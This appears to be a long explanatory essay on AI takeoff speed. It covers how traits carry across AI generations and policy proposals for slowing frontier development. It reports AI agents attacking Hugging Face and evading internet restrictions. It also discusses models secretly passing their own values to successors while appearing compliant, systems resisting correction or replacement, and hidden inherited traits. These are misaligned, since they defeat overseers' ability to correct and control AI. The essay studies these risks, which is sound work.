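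| Generations later | Chance of candour if the first system had it | Chance if the first system lacked it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 8% | 59 points |
| 11 | 45% | 14% | 31 points |
| 17 | 33% | 17% | 17 points |
| 50 | 20.4% | 19.9% | 0.5 points |

The last column shows the first system's influence on the later one, which is 0.9ⁿ after n generations, whatever the bias is. The same 17 months fitted five, 11 or 17 generations, depending on the assumed minimum length of a generation. A company that speeds up its generations could therefore cut its first system's influence from 59% to 17% without shortening the interval.

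Half the influence disappears in about six and a half generations. *Information-Theoretic Reliability--Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026) derives a similar quantity for repeated distillation, in which each student model becomes the next teacher. This quantity is the typical number of generations the chain needs to approach a fixed point, where further distillation no longer changes the model.

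### Iterated learning

The best-developed theory of such chains comes from the study of language. Children learn to speak from people who were once learners themselves, and researchers call this iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where it leads if every learner reasons by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

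where

- h is a hypothesis, such as a possible language.
- d is the data that the learner gets from the previous learner.
- P(h) is the prior, which describes the learner's bias before it sees any data. A language with a high prior needs little evidence before the learner adopts it.

Suppose each learner in a chain samples its hypothesis, so that it adopts a language with a 70% posterior probability 70% of the time, and then produces data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, far down the chain, the chance of finding a given language settles at its prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke.

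The main step of the proof is short. If the previous learner's language already follows the prior, the data it produces follow P(d), and the next learner adopts h with probability

Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself, and under the right conditions every other starting point moves towards it. Intuitively, the first learner supplies one piece of evidence, while the bias acts again at every handover.

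One of their examples has two languages, A and B. Learners initially give A a 60% probability, and each hears a single utterance. Half of all utterances would be the same in both languages, and speakers make errors 5% of the time. A learner taught by a speaker of A ends up speaking B 24% of the time, and a learner taught by a speaker of B ends up speaking A 36% of the time. Each handover therefore preserves 1 − 0.24 − 0.36, or 40%, of the remaining influence. After five handovers 1% is left, and the chance that a learner speaks A is almost exactly 60%.

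If learners heard more utterances, they would identify the language more reliably and the starting language would influence later generations for longer, but the chain would still end at 60%.

### Learners that pick the most probable answer

Other learners always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the example, such a learner adopts B only after hearing an utterance that fits B and doesn't fit A. The starting hypothesis again loses its influence at a similar pace, but the chain now ends with A about 95% of the time. Any prior probability for A between just over 50% and just under 95% leads to the same result.

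Repetition can therefore turn learners' slight preference into near-uniformity, but the first speaker's language gains no advantage from coming first. Anyone who hopes a good early system's effects will grow needs a reason to think the training process also favours its traits.

It is unclear whether a language model learns more like a sampler or a maximiser. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can be interpreted as picking the most probable hypothesis. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes sampling from deterministic choice in language models' answers and offers a method for telling which a model is using. This matters because a mild flaw in the training process would stay mild in a chain of samplers but could come to dominate in a chain of maximisers.

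Experiments support the general picture. Kalish and colleagues (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, had people learn the relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. As the theory predicted, the chains moved towards the participants' shared bias, since most people expect one quantity to rise in a straight line with the other. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that the chains reached that answer within one to four generations from every starting point. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation with 300 generations of ten small neural networks each. The chain started with random meanings for words like "some" and "most" and magnified the individual networks' existing bias towards one orderly kind of meaning.

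### Where AI development differs

The convergence proof needs several assumptions:

- All learners have the same bias and produce data in the same way.
- Each learner gets its data only from the generation before.
- Learners know how likely each hypothesis is to produce the data they see.
- The chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. If it can enter a state and never leave, the start may matter for ever.

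AI companies break at least the first two conditions. They change the training method from one model to the next, so the bias changes too. They also train on human writing and keep old data, so a new model gets information that its predecessor never filtered.

Because the bias can change, early systems have another way to gain lasting influence. A model that helps redesign the training process can alter the bias, and that change will keep acting for as long as developers keep the design. If a model only supplies training data, its influence has to compete with the bias at every later handover.

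### Going back to the original

Developers can also return to a fixed reference, such as a written specification that nobody alters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system keeps its predecessor's candour with probability 0.9 and that training never produces candour by itself. After each generation, developers check the new system against the original specification. If candour is missing, they have a 50% chance of noticing and restoring it. The chance that a system is candid, p, then settles where

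p = 0.9p + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9p)

which gives 91%, and it stays there after 50 generations or 500. Without the check, it would be 0.5% after 50. Even a check that works only one time in ten holds it at 53%.

The check makes the first system's own influence fade faster, by 55% a generation instead of 10%, because a restored trait comes from the specification and not from the previous system. Whoever wrote the specification therefore has the lasting influence. If an early AI system drafted it, that system might still have a great deal of influence after every trace of its training data had disappeared.

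*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) shows how much depends on going back to the source. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. AI players almost always fail when they know nothing about a game, and almost always succeed when given its rules in a note of at most 300 characters. Liu compared one agent that plays eight rounds and remembers everything with a chain of eight agents that play one round each. Each agent in the chain writes a new 300-character note for the next.

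All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four. Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of every earlier round, while the next player still received only 300 characters. On the games where the chain lost the most, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. With one of the models, the notes then stated 47% of a game's facts, compared with 24% in the ordinary chain.

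Most of the damage therefore came from summarising summaries. Telling the writers to record their evidence or to revise the old note carefully made little difference. A rule that takes several rounds to work out is lost when nobody can see those rounds together, and the same could happen to a safety problem that shows up only across several generations of AI. Rereading the original records looks like an easy remedy, at least while they are short enough and somebody has kept them.

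Developers also need a fixed reference for measuring change. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for self-improving systems, scores each new version's drift against the initial model. If developers instead allowed each version to drift two points from the previous one, ten acceptable steps could add up to 20 points of drift from the initial model.

A specification is a weaker anchor than this arithmetic suggests, because its interpretation can drift with each new grader even if its wording stays the same. Keeping an old grader or a set of old human judgements would help, but an old grader may not understand what a much more capable system is doing.

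### A trait passed down ten generations

Subliminal learning can pass a preference from one model to the next through lists of numbers. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long such a preference lasts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen to prefer owls and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. After discarding every answer that contained words, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the rest. That copy produced the numbers used to train the next one, and so on for ten generations, in three separate lineages.

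The first model named an owl in every answer to questions about animals. The share fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. Untreated Qwen never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Between the first and tenth generations, each handover kept about 90% of the preference on average, coincidentally the same share as in the invented example.

The decay slowed, though. Each handover kept about 86% in the early generations and 93% in the later ones. Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction produced by owl training. By the tenth generation, this shift was still about 57% of its original size, and extrapolating its slow decline gives 45% after 100 generations. A constant 90% per handover would leave almost nothing by then. Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference eventually disappears.

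Much of what survived did not show in ordinary use. The researchers did all the training with Qwen's standard system prompt. Without that prompt, the tenth-generation models never named an owl in 180 answers, though the internal signal remained. When the researchers added these models' internal shift to untreated Qwen, it began to name owls even without the prompt. An inherited trait can thus seem to be gone in one setting but remain available in another, which would make it hard for a developer to certify that a fault was gone.

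These lineages were favourable cases. Vo and colleagues picked two of the three because those lineages' first models produced plenty of usable number lists. First models that differed only in their random seed all named owls every time, but the usable share of their output ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, and in one lineage the preference died out. The experiment also covers only one harmless trait. It used small add-on training and the same underlying model throughout, both of which help hidden traits spread.

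The preference never grew stronger over the generations, which seems typical. Vo and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Roe and others that followed seven traits through repeated rounds of training. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew, the model's writing got worse.

### Different starts, similar ends

Guo and colleagues tested more directly whether a chain's starting text loses its influence over later generations. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on text that the previous generation had written, for ten generations of 50,000 passages each. Every generation started again from the original model, so earlier generations could affect later ones only through the text. One chain began with ordinary writing and another with artificial text with perfectly regular grammar.

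One of their measures shows how systematically the form of a sentence follows its meaning. The results for LLaMA-2 were

| Chain | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Perfectly regular text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, best 70% of passages kept each time | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The gap between the two unfiltered chains shrank from 0.11 to 0.02. Guo and colleagues interpret this as convergence on the model's own bias, as in the theory of iterated learning. Ten generations are too few to prove that the chains had stopped changing, but the starting text had clearly lost most of its effect.

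In the filtered chain, a larger model scored the passages on whether a reader could recover information from them, whether they were consistent and whether they survived summarising. Keeping a random 70% of the passages instead had no detectable effect, and that chain ended at 0.33. The scorer and its standards stayed the same for all ten generations, so they acted as a fixed reference.

Rare features disappeared first. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Among irregular verbs, "wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived. If character traits behave like grammar, which nobody has shown, the most fragile would be those a system rarely has occasion to display, such as accepting an emergency shutdown.

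The filtering result also illustrates a remark by quila, one of the two LessWrong commenters who discussed what "shaping" means. When the other doubted that minds are naturally drawn towards being a single cohesive agent, quila replied that attractors depend on both the space of possible minds and the process that selects a mind from it. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the same model and opening text led to different outcomes when the selection rule changed. Anyone who claims that all advanced AI will end up with certain goals therefore has to specify who or what is selecting the systems, and for what.

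### Values that survive a hundred rewrites

Some traits last much longer than the owl preference. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Across 54 runs, all six models wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts, and these values persisted even in a run with more than 100 rewrites.

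This is weaker evidence of inheritance than it appears. The models' internal parameters never changed, so each new version could have drawn the same values from them, like a chain of learners with a constant bias. All the runs also started from an empty prompt, so they don't show whether an unusual starting value would have survived. Finally, Stroganov measured the values stated in the prompts, and a model can state a value without acting on it.

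Some features did disappear. For example, when GPT-4o was told to make itself happier, it removed every reference to being an AI by the tenth version.

The long run shows that a hundred nominal generations may contain very little change, which is another difficulty with counting generations. GPT-4o's output repeatedly described significant improvements, but a judge comparing answers written under successive versions couldn't tell them apart in any of 20 comparisons. One new training method could change more than a hundred such generations.

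### Whether correctability sustains itself

Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that an AI system needs to be only roughly correctable, meaning that it helps people notice and fix its faults, for that trait to last. People want to keep the ability to correct AI systems, so a system that is trying to do what they want will help them keep it, including when it helps build its successor. Its successors should become more correctable over time, so Christiano described a broad basin of attraction around good outcomes.

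A system that is slightly less correctable than it should be may still help to repair the shortfall. The same argument doesn't work for values in general, because a system with slightly wrong values and no interest in correction has a reason to pass the error on to its successors.

In a simple invented version, each system removes half of the shortfall it inherits, and its own training adds 0.02:

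next shortfall = 0.5 × current shortfall + 0.02

A lineage whose shortfall starts at 0.20 goes to 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05, and settles at 0.04. One that starts almost perfect, at 0.01, gets worse and also settles at 0.04. Now suppose that a system with a shortfall above 0.5 resists correction, so that its shortfall grows instead. It would then matter enormously whether the first system's shortfall was above or below 0.5, but its exact value would hardly matter. If Christiano is right, perfecting an early system is less important than getting it inside the basin and reducing the faults that each round of training adds.

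The argument is weakest in assuming that each system removes some of the shortfall. A system can help repair only faults that it or somebody else recognises. Being corrected also interferes with almost any other goal, so training that rewards success at long tasks might reduce correctability faster than the system restores it. Researchers didn't find traits repairing themselves in any of the chain experiments, although they didn't ask the models to try. The closest evidence is the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data that improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on an alignment audit. That was a single step towards a target set by people, whereas the basin argument depends on many steps, including some that people can't check.

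### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argued in 2022 that alignment could fail even after a long run of success. He expects that an AI's capabilities will at some point start to work across many new fields, but that the alignment that held in training will not carry over. He called this moment of failure the "sharp left turn".

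Soares thinks capabilities and goals differ because a system with false beliefs or bad plans will fail at many different tasks, and those failures push it towards good reasoning. Nothing comparable pushes a capable system back towards the goals its developers intended. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people invented contraception once they were capable enough.

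If Soares is right, a steady inheritance rate is a misleading model. A trait might survive ten handovers almost intact and disappear at the eleventh, when the new system meets situations unlike any in its training. Observers could not predict this loss from the earlier handovers or from a smooth rise in capability.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that evolution provides no evidence for this. Evolution adjusted genes, while people did nearly all their learning within a lifetime and lost most of it when they died. Human abilities rose sharply once culture let each generation pass on what it knew, because so much had been lost before. AI training adjusts the learned network directly, and developers already keep the results, so AI can't make the same gain by starting to retain what it learns.

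Pope also denied that human goals changed in the way the argument requires, arguing that people's brains learn what to want from rewards such as food, sex and company. People who grow up in a modern environment therefore learn different wants from those of their ancestors. Evolution never trained people to want descendants, so no such desire failed in a new setting.

Pope's reply greatly weakens the comparison with evolution, on which the case for an abrupt change relies heavily. It does less to show that alignment will carry over, and he accepts that AI that does AI research could improve very quickly. Soares's underlying claim, that the world corrects bad reasoning but not bad goals, also makes sense without the comparison with evolution. The best answer to it is that developers do correct goals in every training run, but this works only for behaviour they can observe. The owl experiment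 is a small example of what they might miss, since the preference was no longer visible once one standing instruction was removed.

### Goal preservation

An AI system's own goals might last longer than the goals people tried to give it. A system with a goal has a reason to build successors that share it, because successors with other goals would probably do less to achieve it. Deliberately building successors this way could raise the inheritance rate far above 0.9. At a rate of 0.99, 61% of the first system's influence survives 50 generations, and at 0.999, 95% does.

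Early influence might not last, because a system that builds a more capable successor faces the same alignment problem as its developers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews mathematical work on this problem. Some of the work shows that idealised agents would preserve their goals under certain conditions, and some examines how an agent could justify trusting a successor it cannot fully simulate. The review adds that a revised system may choose later successors by different standards, so a guarantee about the old system has to be checked again. It treats the behaviour of real language models over long sequences of updates as an open question.

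Researchers have started to test whether current models would try to pass their own values to their successors. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a question in which a model designing its successor can either follow the official specification or secretly give the successor its own values while making it look compliant. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model trains its successor as a continuation of itself, as a subordinate or as a system that follows the operator. A model that regards its successor as another version of itself might have a reason to reproduce its own preferences and ignore its instructions. Answers to hypothetical questions are limited evidence of what a model would do during real training. Preserving a model's goals also benefits people only if they would want to keep those goals.

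### Lock-in

Lock-in can preserve early influence even when inheritance is poor. Griffiths and Kalish use the term "sink" for a state that a chain can enter but never leave. If a chain has several sinks, the chance of ending in each depends on where the chain started, and the proof that the starting state eventually stops mattering no longer applies.

In AI development, a sink might be a system powerful enough to prevent its own replacement, or a group of people who use AI to make their rule permanent. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to force hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and recommends building institutions beforehand to prevent extreme concentrations of power.

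Return to the invented trait that each system inherits with a probability of 0.9, and suppose that after every handover there is a 10% chance that events make the current state permanent. The share of the first system's influence that lasts for ever is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 47%

Without lock-in, the first system's lasting share of influence would fall towards zero. If the chance of lock-in at each handover is 1% instead of 10%, that share is only about 8%, because the first system's influence has usually faded before anything becomes permanent.

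The other 53% goes to whatever the training process happened to produce before lock-in. Lock-in makes a trait permanent whether or not anyone chose it, so a quirk of one training run could last as long as a carefully written constitution.

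## How much correction the interval allows

People can remove a fault in an AI system if they find it before something makes it permanent. A correction cycle is the time they need to notice the fault, decide what to do, fix it and check the fix. Dividing the length of the interval by the length of a correction cycle shows roughly how many times people can get something wrong and recover.

If a cycle takes four months, a ten-year interval allows 30 cycles and a ten-month interval allows two and a half. Four months is an assumption, because nobody has measured a typical cycle, and the length must vary a great deal with the fault. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to work out that the agents were its own, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until seven weeks after the attack began. That is quicker than four months, but another agent got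 round the company's internet restrictions in September, so the first fixes were evidently incomplete.

A decision can take much longer when it requires a law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

### Four cycles in 17 months

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the pace of software progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, which leaves time for four cycles of four months each. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The last column below shows the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 31% longer than the one before.

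| Cycle | Months | Doublings, if each is 24% shorter | Software quality multiplies by | Doublings, if each is 31% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–4 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Second | 4–8 | 1.15 | 2.2 | 0.72 |
| Third | 8–12 | 1.70 | 3.2 | 0.61 |
| Fourth | 12–16 | 3.27 | 9.7 | 0.52 |

Software quality has not quite doubled by the time engineers fix a fault they began work on at the start of the first cycle, but it has risen almost tenfold if they began at the start of the fourth. Quality rises without a jump, yet near the end it rises too fast for correction to keep up.

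The two cases also look nearly the same during the first four-month cycle, so a company whose procedures worked well in that cycle would have learned very little about whether they would still work a year later.

In this model, a tenfold rise means the same chips can run ten times as many AI researchers, whose work somebody has to check.

To fit each correction cycle within one doubling, people would have to shorten the cycle as fast as the doublings shorten, to about two weeks by the ninth doubling. AI could speed up parts of the cycle. Suppose noticing, deciding, fixing and checking take a month each, and AI makes noticing and fixing ten times faster. The cycle then falls from four months to 2.2. Even if noticing and fixing took no time, the cycle would still take two months, because people would still do the deciding and checking. They could hand those stages to AI too, but then a system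 with the fault might be checking whether the fault was gone.

If each generation of AI takes a month to develop, four more generations follow the faulty system during a single four-month cycle. The engineers would then have to find out whether the latest generation still has the fault, and whether a fix designed for the original system works on it.

### Why gradual progress might be safer

Most people who prefer a gradual takeoff do so because they expect faults to show up first in systems too weak to do much damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, caused little economic harm and hurt nobody. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that a more capable swarm with similar motives could have been catastrophic, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet. If he is right, the industry got a warning while the harm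 was still small, whereas in a sudden takeoff the first swarm to misbehave might have been the more capable one.

Small steps also make each system easier to predict from the one before, and they should make it easier to see which projects are pulling ahead. Outsiders would then have a chance to intervene, whereas in a sudden takeoff the outcome depends on the competence of one team.

Extra time is more useful when there are informative systems to study. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. He compares studying them for alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough subjects that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. A longer interval also gives AI more time to do some of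 the safety work itself, as agents did when they corrected ten known faults in small models.

These are good arguments, but they assume that people will use the opportunities they get. Familiarity could make them careless instead. Every new model that causes no disaster makes the next warning sound a little more alarmist, and people stop checking a machine that is usually right. Few people check a calculator's arithmetic by hand, so if one gave a slightly wrong answer once in ten thousand sums, the fault could go unnoticed for years.

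Small steps can also add up to a large risk. Twenty steps, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, carry a combined chance of 18%. That is worse than one leap with a 15% chance, unless people learn enough along the way to make the later steps safer.

### Risks that outpace their remedies

Ord expects AI-driven research to speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction. New capabilities would arrive faster relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand what was happening. If AI sped up everything equally, a compressed decade would contain as much safety research and as many parliamentary debates as an ordinary one. Ord adds that larger gains between releases would take away the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

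The mismatch depends on the field. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could stay roughly level in computer security because both are mostly software, although slow human organisations could still hold defenders back. Biology is much less favourable to defenders. AI might speed up the design of a virus and of a vaccine equally, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and inject it one person at a time. The order of discoveries also matters, since a model able to help with biological weapons could arrive before the safeguards against misuse.

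People may also get worse at correcting AI while it improves. As they do less of the research, they lose the expertise to recognise faults and have fewer chances to come across them. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have already become harder to oversee.

All of this is a stronger argument against a fast takeoff than against a gradual one. If the remedies are slow because factories and legislatures are slow, they benefit most from a longer interval. Even smooth progress, if it is rapid, would leave little time for them to take effect.

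Even in a slow takeoff, early systems may not have the faults that matter in later ones. Developers can't practise catching deception on an AI too weak to deceive them, and Soares's sharp left turn is the extreme version of this worry. The world could also change so much during a long interval that institutions built at its start no longer fit the problems at its end. Early experience would still teach developers how to investigate an incident and stop a training run, and those skills probably carry over better than a list of known faults.

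A longer interval also gives more developers time to catch up. Suppose each developer of advanced AI has a 2% chance a year of making a catastrophic mistake. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of ten developers makes such a mistake is 87%, if their mistakes are independent and nobody gets better at avoiding them. A well-behaved AI system might not prevent this, because an AI that respects people's independence might not stop them from building a dangerous one or from tinkering with its goals.

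But fewer developers would bring a different danger. Ord points out that rapid self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. Chan and colleagues fear that existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think everybody else. A fast takeoff could let somebody rule the rest. Whether that is worse than a slow takeoff in which many developers could cause an accident depends on how likely accidents are and on who would win.

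### How a smooth takeoff could still end badly

There may be no fault in any particular system to correct. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any AI deciding to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, for example, and a state has reasons to keep its taxpayers, soldiers and officials reasonably healthy and content because it needs them.

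Once AI can do the work more cheaply, those reasons weaken. Each replacement looks sensible to whoever makes it, and anyone who holds back loses ground to competitors. The changes also reinforce one another. A state that lives off taxes on AI companies has less need to listen to its citizens, and citizens with less economic weight find it harder to make the state regulate those companies. By the time citizens notice that nobody needs their consent, they may have no way to withhold it. This could happen smoothly over many years, with every AI system doing what its users ask.

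People would still own companies and vote, and they would have very capable AI advisers. If those advisers were on their side, people could ask whether a policy would leave them powerless in twenty years and get an honest answer. This is a serious reason to think people would notice disempowerment as it happened, but it is less convincing about whether they would stop it. People have often understood a collective problem and still failed to solve it, because each of them did better by carrying on as before. Advice would help most while people still had the bargaining power to act on it.

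One forum writer guesses that even after a smooth takeoff, most biological people would die out, or have to give up being recognisably human, some 10 to 80 years later. The writer assumes that early superintelligences are fairly nice, that experiments on near-human AI are informative, and that defensive technology holds off anyone who tries to race ahead, but also that nobody fully solves alignment and no single authority is in charge.

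The argument relies on selection among digital minds, which developers can easily copy and modify. Some lineages of these minds will want to spread as far as they can, and their descendants will inherit that ambition. As long as the solar system has plenty of unused resources, everyone can grow. When the resources run out, the lineages that spread the most will own most of them, and people will be in the way of whatever those lineages want to build. The early systems' kindness helps people only if it survives this competition.

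Expansionist lineages might take decades to gain half of all resources. Suppose, using invented growth rates, that they start with 1% and their resources grow 20% a year, while everyone else's grow 10%. They would reach half after about 53 years.

One reply is that superintelligent beings would see this coming and agree to prevent it. The forum writer accepts that this would work, but only if they act while those who care about people are still dominant. In the example they have a long time, since the expansionists hold only about 12% after 30 years. But if the growth rates were monthly instead of yearly, the same 30 steps would take two and a half years, and change might well be that fast among beings that think thousands of times faster than people.

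Other replies question the assumptions. AI might turn out to be aligned even if nobody could prove it in advance. Defence might be so much easier than attack that slower lineages would lose the distant galaxies but keep their homes. People who controlled obedient superintelligences could be so rich that looking after everyone else would cost them almost nothing. Colonial history counts against this last reply, because people with ordinary human morals had great power over others and used it badly.

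One commenter objected to the planning itself, arguing that somebody who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could not have designed a path to a good future and might have done great harm by trying to force one. The commenter also thought that concentrating enough power to rule out every bad outcome would itself be dangerous, and preferred to deal with the problems already in sight. The forum writer largely agreed about the limits of foresight, but thought that people could still roughly predict the outcome if nobody built safeguards.

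I find the selection argument more persuasive about the direction of the pressure than about its speed or where it ends. It is a good reason to want lasting safeguards early in the interval, no matter how kind the first systems are.

### Making the interval longer

People may be able to lengthen the interval. Ord lists restrictions that laws, industry agreements or company policies could impose, including limits on how much capability may rise per month, compulsory pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. If the 17-month calculation included a rule that each doubling of software quality must take at least four months, its nine doublings would take 36.5 months. Software quality could then at most double during a four-month correction cycle.

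Such a limit needs a measure that companies can't easily get around. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) describes his proposal that the leading companies agree on a score and not go below it until they can understand and monitor their models to a defined standard. The article puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 and OpenAI's latest models below 0.8. Perplexity as usually defined can't fall below 1, so these figures are presumably for a related quantity, such as its logarithm. The proposal also has a large gap, because reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, as Pachocki concedes.

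Governments could also set conditions on continued training. Chan and colleagues suggest that they could require good monitoring of automated research before a company may continue it, and could prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these measures in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. They would also require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their algorithms improve. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, which would fit easily into the same reports and show how many generations of AI pass during each correction cycle.

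In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies issued a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatories and does not call for a slowdown. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, on the grounds that no company or country wants to slow down alone. One signatory commented that this would work only if done internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse.

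Amodei's September essay went further, saying the industry must slow down. He proposed three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that outsiders could verify the companies' claims about their own safety. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the sequel published on 30 November, reported that evaluators had begun work.

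### A waiting period between generations

The sequel also proposes a legal speed limit, described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). After training a frontier model with substantially greater abilities, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, but may still use the new model for safety and security research in that time once it has judged internal use safe.

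This rule directly affects the time between generations. In the invented schedule, the first generation takes three months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Suppose that no work on the next model happens during the wait.

| Wait after each new model | Generations finished in 17 months |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| 14 days | 8 |
| 60 days | 4 |
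| 90 days | 3 |

A 60-day wait cuts the number of generations by almost two-thirds. If each generation preserves 90% of the first system's remaining influence, 66% of that influence would be left after those 17 months instead of 31%. This is desirable only if the first system was good. A fixed wait also sets a minimum generation time, so by Ord's theorem progress could be very fast but could never reach a vertical asymptote.

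In practice the effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because people and older models could keep working on the next generation during the newest model's waiting period. The effect would also depend on what counted as "substantially" greater ability, since a company might split one big upgrade into several that were each too small to trigger the rule. Or it might save up its improvements for fewer upgrades, which would make each step larger and harder to predict from the last.

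Two weeks is also a short time to learn how a new model behaves. Ninety days is closer to the assumed four-month cycle, and would at least give people a chance to notice a fault and decide what to do before the model helped build its successor.

### The case against slowing down

The most common argument against slowing down is competition. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the slowdown may only change who builds superintelligence. Removing that worry would require an agreement that both sides could verify, and no such agreement exists.

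ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests the argument with numbers. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies seem to recover about half of that by learning from American models, for example by training on their outputs. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to learn from for about six months, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

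The estimate of how much Chinese companies gain from copying relies on little evidence and could go out of date. Anthropic says early signs suggest its defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese companies will fall further behind at first, but a later American slowdown will slow them less. Still, ChinaTalk's calculation is a good argument against assuming that China gains a month for every month America delays.

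Domestic rivals may be the more immediate problem. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Delay means lost lives as well as lost money. Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On the assumption most favorable to opponents of delay, superintelligence would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, so a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so the delay would save lives on balance if it cut the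 chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. People who think the danger is negligible can reasonably oppose even a short delay. For someone who puts it at 10%, a year's delay that cut it to 9% would be worthwhile.

Some people think the acceleration is negligible, or at least that the companies exaggerate it. In Scientific American's June article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no real cause for concern, and said that the growing share of code written by AI showed only that the technology was helpful. METR's later finding of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic weakens that position, though some people will remain unconvinced because the data come from one company and are largely secret.

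The power to halt a company is also open to abuse. Chan and colleagues, who favour such powers, warn that a government could use badly designed ones to slow every company except a favourite. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei's sequel discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also argued that regulating frontier companies lets the established ones write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei does ask for clear procedures before a regulator blocks a model, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Neither would stop a determined government from picking favourites. Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days before the essay appeared, so suspicion about its motives is also fair, though it could still be right about the risk.

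### Where things stood in early December 2026

Others think Amodei, who calls a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, asks for far too little. Paul Christiano had called in November for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The group had already published a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Chan and colleagues cite on how to verify agreements to pace AI and how countries might deter one another from scaling up automated research.

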